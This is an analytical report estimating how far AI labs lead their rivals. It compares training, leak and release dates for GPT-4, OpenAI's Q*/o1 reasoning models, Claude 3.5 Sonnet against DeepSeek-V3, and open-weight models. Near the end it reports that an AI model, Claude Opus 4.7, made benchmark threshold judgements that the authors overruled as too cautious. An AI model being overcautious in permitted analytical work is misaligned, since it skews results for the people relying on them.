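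Rivals also had little need of GPT-4 as evidence that larger language models were worth building. They had GPT-3, DeepMind's published work on scaling and, from the end of November, ChatGPT. Although ChatGPT ran on a weaker model, competitors could already react to OpenAI's progress by responding to it. OpenAI doubted how much a quiet launch of GPT-4 could achieve, because it had learned from recent releases that new abilities attract attention once people can use them.

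The seven months did hide how large the improvement was. A researcher at another company might have expected GPT-4 to beat GPT-3.5, but would not have known that OpenAI had a base model scoring 86.4% on MMLU, or that some of a large model's abilities could be predicted so accurately from small training runs. Such predictions make an expensive run much less risky. A rival with that information in August could have committed money and chips to a similar model half a year sooner.

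No rival is known to have matched GPT-4 in the six and a half months between the end of its training and its release, which suggests that the closest one needed longer than that. The release showed rivals what GPT-4 could do, so how long they would have taken without that knowledge cannot be observed. Bing's preview may have shown them five weeks earlier. The 12 months from GPT-4's release to Claude 3 Opus do not measure unaided work, because Anthropic knew throughout what GPT-4 could do. Subtracting the assumed holding times of one, three and six months leaves about 11, nine or six months from disclosure to a match.

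Anthropic and Google had to do that work without details that would have made it easier. OpenAI left the model's size, training computation, data and methods out of its technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Rivals could still see from the release what level of performance was possible.

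## OpenAI's reasoning models: reported in November 2023, released in September 2024

OpenAI has said when GPT-4 finished training, but it has given no such date for o1-preview, the first reasoning model the public could use. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, which had comparable scores in mathematics, 69 days later, on 20 November 2024. But journalists first reported on 22 November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could reportedly do mathematics, and counting from those reports, the lag is 364 days. OpenAI's actual lead depends on what it had in the autumn of 2023 and when DeepSeek first had the same thing.

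### How OpenAI taught a language model to reason

OpenAI was working on reasoning long before anyone outside the company had heard of Q*. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined in 2021 to work on reasoning, showed some of his first slides. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold in a day if it sold 29 bags, then 17 more in the afternoon, and each bag weighed 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked out the morning and the afternoon separately and correctly answered 322. This needed no extra training, but it worked only some of the time, and the model couldn't sustain a line of thought for long. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so GPT-3's training text contained few examples of it.

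*The real research behind the wild rumors*, a late 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes two methods OpenAI had published for getting better answers. In 2021, OpenAI had a language model write 100 solutions to a grade-school word problem and a second model, called a verifier, pick the best one. In May 2023, it reported work on harder problems, using a verifier that judged every step of a solution. To train that verifier, OpenAI hired people to mark 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

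OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, a method that needs much less human grading. Its researchers have described their version only in general terms. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a study of this kind of training, notes that most attempts to match o1 relied on problems whose answers a program can check.

The training produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. Ahmed El-Kishky, another speaker in the OpenAI talk, said that the model learned to notice its own mistakes, abandon an unpromising approach and split a hard problem into smaller ones. It also gave better answers when OpenAI let it reason for longer, which used more computation on each question.

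A report that OpenAI "had a model that could reason" could therefore refer to a prompt from 2021, a verifier from May 2023 or the reinforcement learning behind o1. Only the reinforcement learning is a sensible starting point for measuring OpenAI's lead in reasoning models.

### What OpenAI had by the autumn of 2023

The best evidence for the date of the first demonstration comes from Noam Brown, who joined OpenAI in 2023. In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024), a podcast episode recorded the day before the full version of o1 came out, he recalled that when his team let a model think for longer, it began trying different strategies and correcting itself. This impressed him more than the better scores did. A machine-made summary on the site TubeGraph dates the change to "around October 2023" and places the remark at 14 minutes and 14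 seconds. Automatic summaries can garble dates, so anyone relying on the month should check the recording. Brown was also recalling events from more than a year earlier.

Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman described what sounds like the same moment in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the company had built several specialised maths systems. Then a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and take a step back. Lightman had thought a model that only predicts the next token would never do this. Brown said his own conviction probably dated from about the same time. Neither gave a month, so the interview supports Brown's account of what happened but not his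 date.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have been referring to this work on 16 November 2023, when he told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. That would date the latest advance to early November. But he didn't name the project, and chief executives often talk up their companies at such events.

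The board fired Altman the next day, and the first Q* reports appeared on 22 November, shortly after he got his job back. The Information, a technology news site, reported a breakthrough that would let OpenAI build far more powerful models, and said the new model could solve mathematical problems it hadn't seen before. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity.

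Reuters had not seen the letter, and Understanding AI pointed out that later reporting had not connected Altman's firing to Q*. Accounts of OpenAI's response differed. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed a source's claim that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a memo to staff. Tech Newsday (2023) reported that she had told staff about the media stories without confirming their accuracy, but it also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged internally that Q* existed. It is therefore fairly certain that the project existed, but not that it played a role in the firing.

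The reports also reveal little about how good Q* was. Reuters described Q* as doing mathematics at the level of grade-school students, but GPT-4 had already scored 92% on OpenAI's own set of grade-school problems when it came out in March 2023. Q* could still have been an important result if, for example, a much smaller model had taught itself to solve such problems. But nobody could have told from the published description alone whether OpenAI had something like o1.

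The reports also do not date the result. The Information wrote that OpenAI had built systems for basic mathematics "earlier this year". Understanding AI reasoned that because OpenAI was still paying people to check solutions for its May 2023 paper, any breakthrough in automatic checking must have come in the few months before November. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* guessed June or July 2023, because press coverage had given him the impression that the board was already discussing Q* around August.

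The date of the first demonstration is therefore known only approximately, and is probably between June and mid-November 2023. Brown's date of October gives a holding time of 317 to 347 days before the release of o1-preview, while the commenter's date of June or July gives 13 to 16 months. Both dates could be right if OpenAI got reinforcement learning to work on mathematics in the summer and Brown saw the model correct itself in the autumn.

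### From Q* to Strawberry to o1

Little more came out until July 2024, when Tong and Paul (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, that Q* was now called Strawberry. They cited an inside source and an internal OpenAI document that they had seen in May but could not date. Two people told them that, earlier in 2024, they had watched what OpenAI staff called demonstrations of Q*, in which the system answered difficult science and mathematics questions that no commercially available model could.

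The same story gave the first real description of the method. Strawberry was a way of post-training a model, and one source compared it to STaR, a technique Stanford researchers developed in 2022 in which a model improves by repeatedly creating its own training data. OpenAI later described a similar method to STaR, in that both methods train a model on reasoning it produced.

OpenAI had also shown staff a research project with new reasoning skills at a company meeting on 9 July. The company confirmed the meeting but not what it had shown, and Tong and Paul couldn't determine whether the project was Strawberry. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), OpenAI's leaders told staff at the meeting that the company was "on the cusp" of systems with human-level problem-solving.

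The link between Strawberry and o1 is firm. Metz (2024) reported it for Bloomberg on the day of the release, and Brown and Lightman discussed the origin of the name in the Sequoia interview. The link between Q* and Strawberry depends on the Reuters story. Axios repeated it but attributed it to Reuters, so it isn't a second source. One of the Sequoia interviewers remarked that Strawberry was a more relatable name than Q-Star, and neither researcher objected, but that doesn't confirm the link.

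On this evidence, Q* and o1 very probably came from the same research programme, but they may have used different methods. OpenAI had tried several specialised systems before the one that worked, and the Q* reported in November could have been one of them. If Brown's October date is right, the new method already existed before the November reports, and the leak was more likely about that method.

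OpenAI did not have o1 in November 2023. When it released o1-preview almost ten months later, it still called the model an early one. It published much better scores for the full o1 that same day, but didn't release that model until 5 December.

| Date | Event | Quality of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Around October 2023 | Brown sees a model correct itself when it thinks for longer | Recollection after more than a year, in a machine-made summary |
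| 22 November 2023 | First press reports of Q* | Exact for the reports, but only a latest possible date for the result |
| Early 2024 | Two people watch Q* demonstrations | Unnamed sources, no month |
| May 2024 | Reuters sees an OpenAI document about Strawberry | Latest possible date for the document |
| 9 July 2024 | OpenAI shows staff a reasoning project | Exact, but possibly a different project |
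| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes scores for the full o1 | Exact |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | Exact |

In the Redwood Research essay on insider information, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for 10 months. They base this on Q* existing by November 2023, so the figure comes from the press reports and is not separate evidence for an early date. More accurately, OpenAI had an early result for at least 295 days before it released o1-preview, and had the finished model for a shorter time that it has not disclosed.

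### When rivals released their own reasoning models

R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview mainly in mathematics. The forum post announcing it described it as stronger than o1-preview in mathematics, about equal in coding and weaker in other tasks, based largely on DeepSeek's own results. One user found it level with o1-preview on high-school competition problems, but noticeably worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

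The financial news site LongPort reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, also released a reasoning model, k0-math, in November 2024, followed by a model that could reason about images in December. Google released its first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, 98 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 both came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

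DeepSeek and Moonshot presented R1 and k1.5, unlike the November models, as matches for the full o1. LongPort wrote that k1.5 had "fully caught up" with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. LongPort made that judgement at launch, so it probably depends on Moonshot's own tests.

Latent Space's podcast page *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* also lists Anthropic among the companies that followed o1 "shortly after", but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. Another commenter on the forum post found this puzzling, because he thought DeepSeek surely had neither more computing power nor better researchers than both Anthropic and Google. He suggested, without evidence, that the two companies might be holding models back for safety reasons, or that Anthropic had built a reasoning model for internal use and trained Claude on its output.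 Anthropic had, however, held back its first Claude for months in 2022, so DeepSeek's early release doesn't prove that it was the first to match OpenAI.

### The 69-, 130-, 364- and 425-day intervals

| Counting from | To R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | To DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's recollection, October 2023 | 386 to 416 days | 447 to 477 days |
| First Q* reports, 22 November 2023 | 364 days | 425 days |
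| Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 69 days | 130 days |
| Release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | Not a match for the full o1 | 46 days |

The 69 days began with OpenAI's public demonstration on 12 September. From then on, anyone at DeepSeek could see that the approach worked and roughly how well, so the interval doesn't show how long the company would have needed to discover it alone. DeepSeek must have had a working model before it released one, so it matched OpenAI at most 69 days after the disclosure. The work itself may have taken longer, because DeepSeek may have started well before September.

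The 130 days also measure the time taken to match a result after its disclosure, but for a harder target. OpenAI published the full o1's scores on 12 September, so DeepSeek and Moonshot knew the target scores 130 days before they claimed to have matched them. Counting from the full o1's release instead gives 46 days, which makes the two companies look almost three times as fast. Some of the 130 days probably had little to do with reasoning. *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, an article about Moonshot, notes that DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, a large model it released only at Christmas 2024. In November, DeepSeek may already have known how to train a reasoning model and been waiting for a better model to train.

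The 364-day and 425-day intervals both run from a leak about an early result to the release of a finished model, a process that took OpenAI itself at least 295 days. So although both start before OpenAI had disclosed anything, they don't show how long rivals took to rediscover the technique. If DeepSeek had first demonstrated the technique on the day of the leak and then worked at OpenAI's pace, the interval would still have been about 10 months, even though OpenAI would have been only weeks ahead.

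The lag identity gives a fairer comparison, between the two companies' first demonstrations. Using Brown's October date, OpenAI's holding time, from first demonstration to release, was 317 to 347 days. The release lag to R1-Lite-Preview was 69 days. DeepSeek's internal lag was therefore 386 to 416 days minus its own holding time. If DeepSeek's holding time was three months, OpenAI led by about 10 months; if it was six months, by about seven. If it was as long as OpenAI's, the lead was about the same as the release lag, a little over two months.

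DeepSeek could well have been faster than OpenAI, because it could compare its work with o1-preview for the last 69 days of that work. But there is no published date for DeepSeek's first demonstration of the technique, so OpenAI's lead in discovering it could have been anywhere from a couple of months to a little over a year.

The commenter who dated Q* to the summer of 2023 made a similar point the day R1-Lite-Preview appeared. He thought the release fitted the usual view that Chinese developers were six to 12 months behind. He also warned that DeepSeek might be more than a year and a half behind if its method turned out to be a dead end and it had to start again. R1 came out 61 days later, which makes it very unlikely that the method was a dead end.

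### What DeepSeek and Moonshot were doing before o1

DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning on mathematics at least seven months before o1-preview came out. Its *DeepSeekMath* paper, from February 2024, introduced a training method called group relative policy optimisation, which it later used for R1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each one gets a score. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation:

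advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight solutions are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. Because each solution is compared with its group's average, DeepSeek didn't have to train another large network to estimate how well the model should be doing, which saved memory and computation.

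In the February paper, this training raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful, but the solutions were of ordinary length, and DeepSeek did not report the long, self-correcting chains of thought that had impressed Brown. The paper therefore doesn't establish when DeepSeek first demonstrated a reasoning model, but it does show that the company had much of what it needed to build one. Before running these experiments, DeepSeek had to collect a great deal of mathematical text and train a model on it, so the project almost certainly began before the Q* reports, which appeared less than three months before the paper.

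Moonshot may have come closer. Flood Sung, a researcher there, has reportedly recalled that the company tried long chains of thought early on and set them aside. This account is unconfirmed and deserves the same caution as Amodei's story about the first Claude, because an early date makes a company that came second look better. It fits Moonshot's priorities at the time, although a company can focus on long inputs without ever having tried long chains of thought. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* traces the company's belief that "lossless long context is everything" back to October 2023, when it released a chatbot that could take in 200,000 characters at once.

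If Sung's account is right and the experiments took place at about the time Brown remembers, Moonshot had the idea almost as early as OpenAI but fell behind because OpenAI put far more people and computing power into it. Brown has similarly attributed OpenAI's success to recognising the potential of longer thinking and investing heavily in it despite the risk. In that case, OpenAI's lead came largely from a decision about what to fund, and a rival could change its own funding as soon as o1 showed that the work was worthwhile.

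### What the rumours told rivals

One could object that none of these intervals measures secrecy, because rivals had known which approach to investigate since November 2023. A leak ends independent discovery as defined here, so nothing DeepSeek did after 22 November 2023 strictly counts as independent discovery. But the reports could have helped rivals a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what they contained.

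The November stories contained almost no technical detail, but they prompted guesses, some of them good. Timothy Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, concluded from public clues alone that OpenAI was probably combining a language model with a search through many lines of reasoning, ideally with reinforcement learning as well. One clue was that OpenAI had hired Brown, who wrote in June 2023 that he wanted to make the methods from his game-playing systems general, even if each answer took 1,000 times longer. Another was an October 2023 interview in which Shane Legg of Google DeepMind argued that language models needed to search through possibilities. So Google DeepMind was interested in the same problem before the leak. The leak added a reason to think that somebody had made progress on it.

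Lee was right about reinforcement learning, but search turned out to be unnecessary. DeepSeek and Moonshot both matched o1 without search, and DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it had tried tree search without success. A rival that took the November rumours seriously could easily have spent months on search. According to Brown, his colleagues discussed many ways to make a model correct itself, then tried letting it think for longer as a baseline, and that was what worked.

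Tong and Paul's July story, which appeared two months before o1-preview, was a much better guide because it described a post-training method similar to one already published. By August, according to R&D World (2024), people expected a release as early as the autumn and took a post by Altman about strawberries as a hint. OpenAI had also been privately telling developers and other outsiders that a large improvement in reasoning was close.

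Rivals learned far more from the release itself. They could test o1-preview on their own problems, and they could see from OpenAI's published results that its scores kept rising as it thought for longer. OpenAI hid most of the model's chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a model's weights private. But OpenAI published some complete examples. The commenter who thought DeepSeek was six to 12 months behind considered those examples an important hint, and added that catching up is always much easier once someone has proved that an idea works.

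The timing of the rivals' models seems to support him. No rival released a general reasoning model in the 295 days between the Q* reports and o1-preview, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Google all did in the next 130 days. That looks like strong evidence that they were responding to the demonstration rather than the rumours.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because reasoning models took a long time to develop. By Brown's dating, OpenAI needed 317 to 347 days to go from its first demonstration to a release. A rival that got the method working on the day of the first Q* reports and then moved at the same speed would have released its model between 4 October and 3 November 2024. R1-Lite-Preview came out 17 days after the later date. The dates are therefore almost as consistent with a company that acted on the rumours as with one that started later and sped up after seeing o1-preview.

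Only Buck and Anders make a direct claim about what rivals knew. They have heard that OpenAI was secretive about training on chains of thought but wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it. This is hearsay, with no source or date. If true, it counts against the idea that the rumours gave the method away, because at least some rivals still didn't know about it when OpenAI thought they did. It would also mean that OpenAI underestimated its own lead.

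OpenAI's behaviour doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Tong and Paul's source said that the workings of Strawberry were a closely held secret even inside the company. Brown recalled that when a puzzle about counting the letters in "strawberry" became popular online, his team worried that someone had leaked the project's name. Both accounts suggest that OpenAI thought it had something to protect, but it could have assumed that its rivals knew the general idea and still guarded the details that made it work. The "other companies" were most likely American ones, whose employees talk to OpenAI's and to Redwood's. What DeepSeek and Moonshot knew in early 2024 is a separate question, which OpenAI's staff were probably in a poor position to judge.

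## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3: a lag counted from training dates

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when it first got a reasoning model to work, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given training dates for V3, the ordinary language model from which DeepSeek made R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024 and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay. He concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to US models 7 to 10 months older.

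Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, so the lag by release date was about six months (189 days). Amodei's estimate is unusual because it dates both models by when they were trained, but it depends on the meaning of several words he didn't define.

### Recomputing the seven to ten months

Amodei dates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training to nine to 12 months before his essay, which is late January to late April 2024. To get a lag of seven to ten months, he must have subtracted two months, which puts V3's training in late November. But by his own dates, DeepSeek could have trained V3 as early as the start of November or as late as 26 December, so the lag could be anything from six months (late April to early November) to 11 (late January to late December).

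The lag could also range from 9 to 12 months because training itself took time, with 12 months counted from its start and 9 from its end. If Anthropic started training Sonnet in January and finished in April, the two dates would give lags three months apart.

| What is compared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 20 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 6 months |
| Training, all dates Amodei's wording allows | Late January to late April 2024 | 1 November to 26 December 2024 | 6 to 11 months |
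| Start of training, if he meant its duration | Late January 2024 | Early November 2024 | 9 months |
| End of training, if he meant its duration | Late April 2024 | December 2024 | 7 to 8 months |

The software developer Simon Willison also understood the range as a training period. He found it odd that Sonnet, when asked, gives April 2024 as its training cut-off, the date of its most recent training text, because he expected the cut-off to be at the start of training. Models can be wrong about their own cut-offs, and Anthropic could have added newer text partway through. But if the text ran to April, Anthropic can't have finished training in January. That makes the lags of ten or 11 months unlikely and favours seven or eight.

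### Which Sonnet, and which kind of training

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October. One reader of the essay worked out that Anthropic held the June version for two to five months after training, or the October version for six to nine. Amodei probably meant the June version, because elsewhere in the essay he says Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. That puts the Claude release in June 2024.

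The lag between training dates is the same for either version of Sonnet, since both calculations start from the same months, but the choice of version changes how much the release dates understate that lag. DeepSeek released V3 about two months after the October Sonnet, so using that version's release date would understate Anthropic's lead by four to nine months.

Amodei may also have combined facts about two versions of Sonnet. When he wrote that Sonnet was still ahead of V3 in many tests, he may have been thinking of results for the October version, which was then current. If so, he took the date from the earlier version and the performance from the improved one, and V3 may have come close to a model much less than seven months old.

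Amodei doesn't say whether "training" includes post-training either. For GPT-4, OpenAI's similar wording most likely referred to pretraining. If he also meant pretraining for Sonnet, Anthropic spent part of the two to five months before release on post-training. He describes V3 as a purely pretrained model, though a footnote adds that it had the small amount of reinforcement learning that was normal before reasoning models. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December, so a training period of November and December probably includes its post-training.

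Comparing the end of Sonnet's pretraining with the end of V3's post-training would overstate the lag. The error can't be large if his dates for DeepSeek are right, because V3 was released only 55 days after 1 November, and most of that time must have gone into pretraining.

### How close V3 came to Sonnet

Amodei wrote that V3 came close to the best US models on some important tasks but that Sonnet was much better at others, such as real-world coding. By his account, V3 had not yet matched Sonnet, so the lag was at least seven to ten months.

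He also gave numbers that allow a rough correction. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, which relates a model's performance to its training cost. This means V3 was about as good as a US model trained for half as much money. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given performance falls about fourfold each year, or by half every six months. At that rate, a company with Sonnet's budget could have trained a model as good as V3 six months before Sonnet. Adding those six months makes the lag 13 to 16 months.

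That correction is probably too big. Companies were also spending more on training each year, so the best models were improving faster than falling costs alone would suggest, and a twofold gap represented less than six months of progress. The factor of two was also only a guess. Amodei introduced it to argue that if costs fall fourfold in a year and V3 was half as good, V3 could cost an eighth as much as a year-old US model without beating the trend.

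DeepSeek does better in other people's tests. SemiAnalysis ran four benchmarks from the period, scaled each so that the best model scored 100, and averaged the results. V3 averaged 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so V3 nearly matched it after seven and a half months. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

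These results don't refute what Amodei said about coding. The four benchmarks SemiAnalysis used cover multiple-choice questions, word problems and short programs, and the best models of 2024 already scored close to the maximum on them. A model could do as well as GPT-4o on such tests and still be much worse than Sonnet at working on a real program.

### What Amodei had to gain, and what survives

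Amodei wrote the essay to defend US export controls on advanced chips, and he ran the company whose model he compared with V3. A long lag made Claude look better and supported his argument that V3 was an expected step in a trend of falling costs and that the controls hadn't failed. But he also called DeepSeek's engineers very talented and China a serious competitor, and a very long lag would have weakened those claims.

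His date for Anthropic's model is also more reliable than his date for DeepSeek's. He must have been able to find out exactly when Anthropic trained Sonnet, even though he published only a three-month range. He gave no source for DeepSeek's dates, and he said outsiders couldn't determine everything about its models. If DeepSeek had finished V3 at the end of September and held it for three months, the lag would have been five to eight months.

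Still, it is fairly safe to say that Anthropic had finished at least the pretraining of Sonnet about two months before release. DeepSeek probably held V3 for less time before release, since it trained such a large model so close to Christmas. If so, by the lag identity, DeepSeek was a month or two further behind than the gap between the release dates. Comparing Sonnet's internal date with V3's release date would have given a lag of eight to 11 months, because it counts Anthropic's holding time and ignores DeepSeek's.

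None of these figures measures how long DeepSeek would have needed without Anthropic's example. DeepSeek could use Sonnet for more than four months before November, and Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models.

### Anthropic's 18 and six months

In September 2025, Anthropic gave Congress figures that are hard to reconcile with the essay. In *Questions for the Record*, Jack Clark (2025), Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told a US House committee that R1 had temporarily narrowed the US lead over China from 18 months to six. He based the claim on tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for abilities that could threaten national security, but he didn't say which models or dates the team had compared.

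The red team could easily have got six months from release dates. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months (130 days) after o1-preview and exactly seven months after the June version of Sonnet. Clark said that R1 was competitive with US models in mathematics but behind on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging a four-month lag in mathematics with a lag of seven months or more in other subjects could give about six months. Counting from OpenAI's first demonstration of a reasoning model, probably around October 2023, would give about 15 months, so the red team almost certainly didn't count from there.

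The 18-month figure is harder to explain. DeepSeek released V3 only 25 days before R1, and Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind. The US lead therefore can't have been 18 months just before R1's release unless Anthropic had changed its mind about V3 or was measuring something different. Clark may have treated V3 and R1 as a single advance, since he described V3 as the model underlying R1. In that case, the 18-month figure would refer to a time before December 2024.

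One pair of release dates gives a lag of 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B on 19 September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.3 and GPT-4 scores 126.0, though the scores come from different editions. But Qwen2.5-72B was probably not the first Chinese model to match GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind US ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

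Internal dates could account for that difference. If the 14-month maximum was the time China took to match GPT-4, adding the roughly seven months OpenAI held the model before release and subtracting three for the Chinese developer gives 18. But Clark's answer gives no sign that Anthropic made this calculation, and the three months are an assumption chosen to produce that total.

It is also unclear why Clark called the narrowing temporary. He estimated that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, was about six months behind the US frontier in most areas, the same lag he gave for R1 in January. He may have meant that the gap had widened by September because DeepSeek had not released another major model by then.

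Other estimates of R1-0528's lag range from three months to more than eight. Epoch AI scores it at 142.2, almost level with the full o1 (142.8) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0). OpenAI had released the full o1 a little under six months before R1-0528, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out three months before it. But Clark said R1-0528 was generally behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SemiAnalysis's tests, the original R1 was 12.1 points short of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and R1-0528 closed that gap eight and a half months after that model's release.

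Clark used the same answers to ask Congress for stronger export controls. The request seemed urgent because the lead had suddenly shrunk from 18 months to six, and the fact that it had stopped shrinking suggested the existing controls were working. His figures are best treated as the judgement of a well-informed company with a stake in the outcome, and they aren't precise enough to use in the lag identity.

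### How the standard series count

The usually cited series on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones all use release dates. Epoch AI's estimate of four months for January to May 2026 is probably the best known. Because its index scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples.

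This rule is generous. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, available since 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Going by the scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Kimi could well beat Gemini in 5% of the samples, in which case Epoch would start counting the lag only when a closed company released something clearly better. This is why Epoch's average lag is two months longer if the open model must have the higher score.

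The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition, from October 2025, put the average gap since January 2023 at about 7 points, or three months. Epoch calls the increase slight, and the one-month change is smaller than the difference between its two rules for catching up.

The study cited earlier, which put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones, measures the lag differently. It covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and divides each into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time from the first closed model to reach it to the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 crossed in January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The study includes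 about 110 such measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The authors suspect that developers of open models train on material resembling the public tests, and that the private tests therefore show those developers' real position better. But they list reasons why the private figure could be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make the models slightly worse. The first model to cross a threshold has also often had a lucky run, which favours closed models if the testers try more of them. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of the judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first, and the authors overruled it where they thought it too cautious.

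Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists its work on the subject, included no newer general estimate as of late November 2026, but Epoch had published narrower ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

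The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The gap was about seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests.

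Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described the report containing the estimate as partly advocacy.

The most recent series is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each important open model, he looked up the day a public closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open model, was 175 days behind.

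By the day Raschka published, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time. Lags measured only on release days leave it out, so they can look shorter than Epoch's average even for the same models.

### Adding holding times to Epoch AI's four months

Raschka says developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the holding times and the release lag stay fairly steady over the period, the lag identity shows how much this could matter. The table below applies the identity to Epoch's figure of four months.

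| Closed developer's holding time | Open developer holds for 0 months | Open developer holds for 1 month | Open developer holds for 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 11 months | 10 months | 8 months |

Two months is the shortest holding time consistent with Amodei's dates for the June version of Sonnet, and seven months is about how long OpenAI held GPT-4. The middle value is close to an estimate by SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable, the public model based on Mythos, 114 days later. V3 is the only guide here for open developers, and DeepSeek held it for less than two months if Amodei is right. An internal lag of five to seven months therefore seems more likely than four. Under Epoch's stricter rule for catching up, the lag would be seven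 to nine months.

Open developers would have to wait four months longer than closed ones to release their models for the two groups' internal models to be equally capable. That isn't impossible, but open developers attract users by publishing weights, so they have a reason not to wait.

Changes in how long developers hold models before release can also distort the trend. In SemiAnalysis's tests, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first of the current generation of AI agents. SemiAnalysis considered whether closed developers only seem easier to catch now because they spend longer on safety testing before release. It rejected this explanation because long holds also occurred in the past. By its count, OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days.

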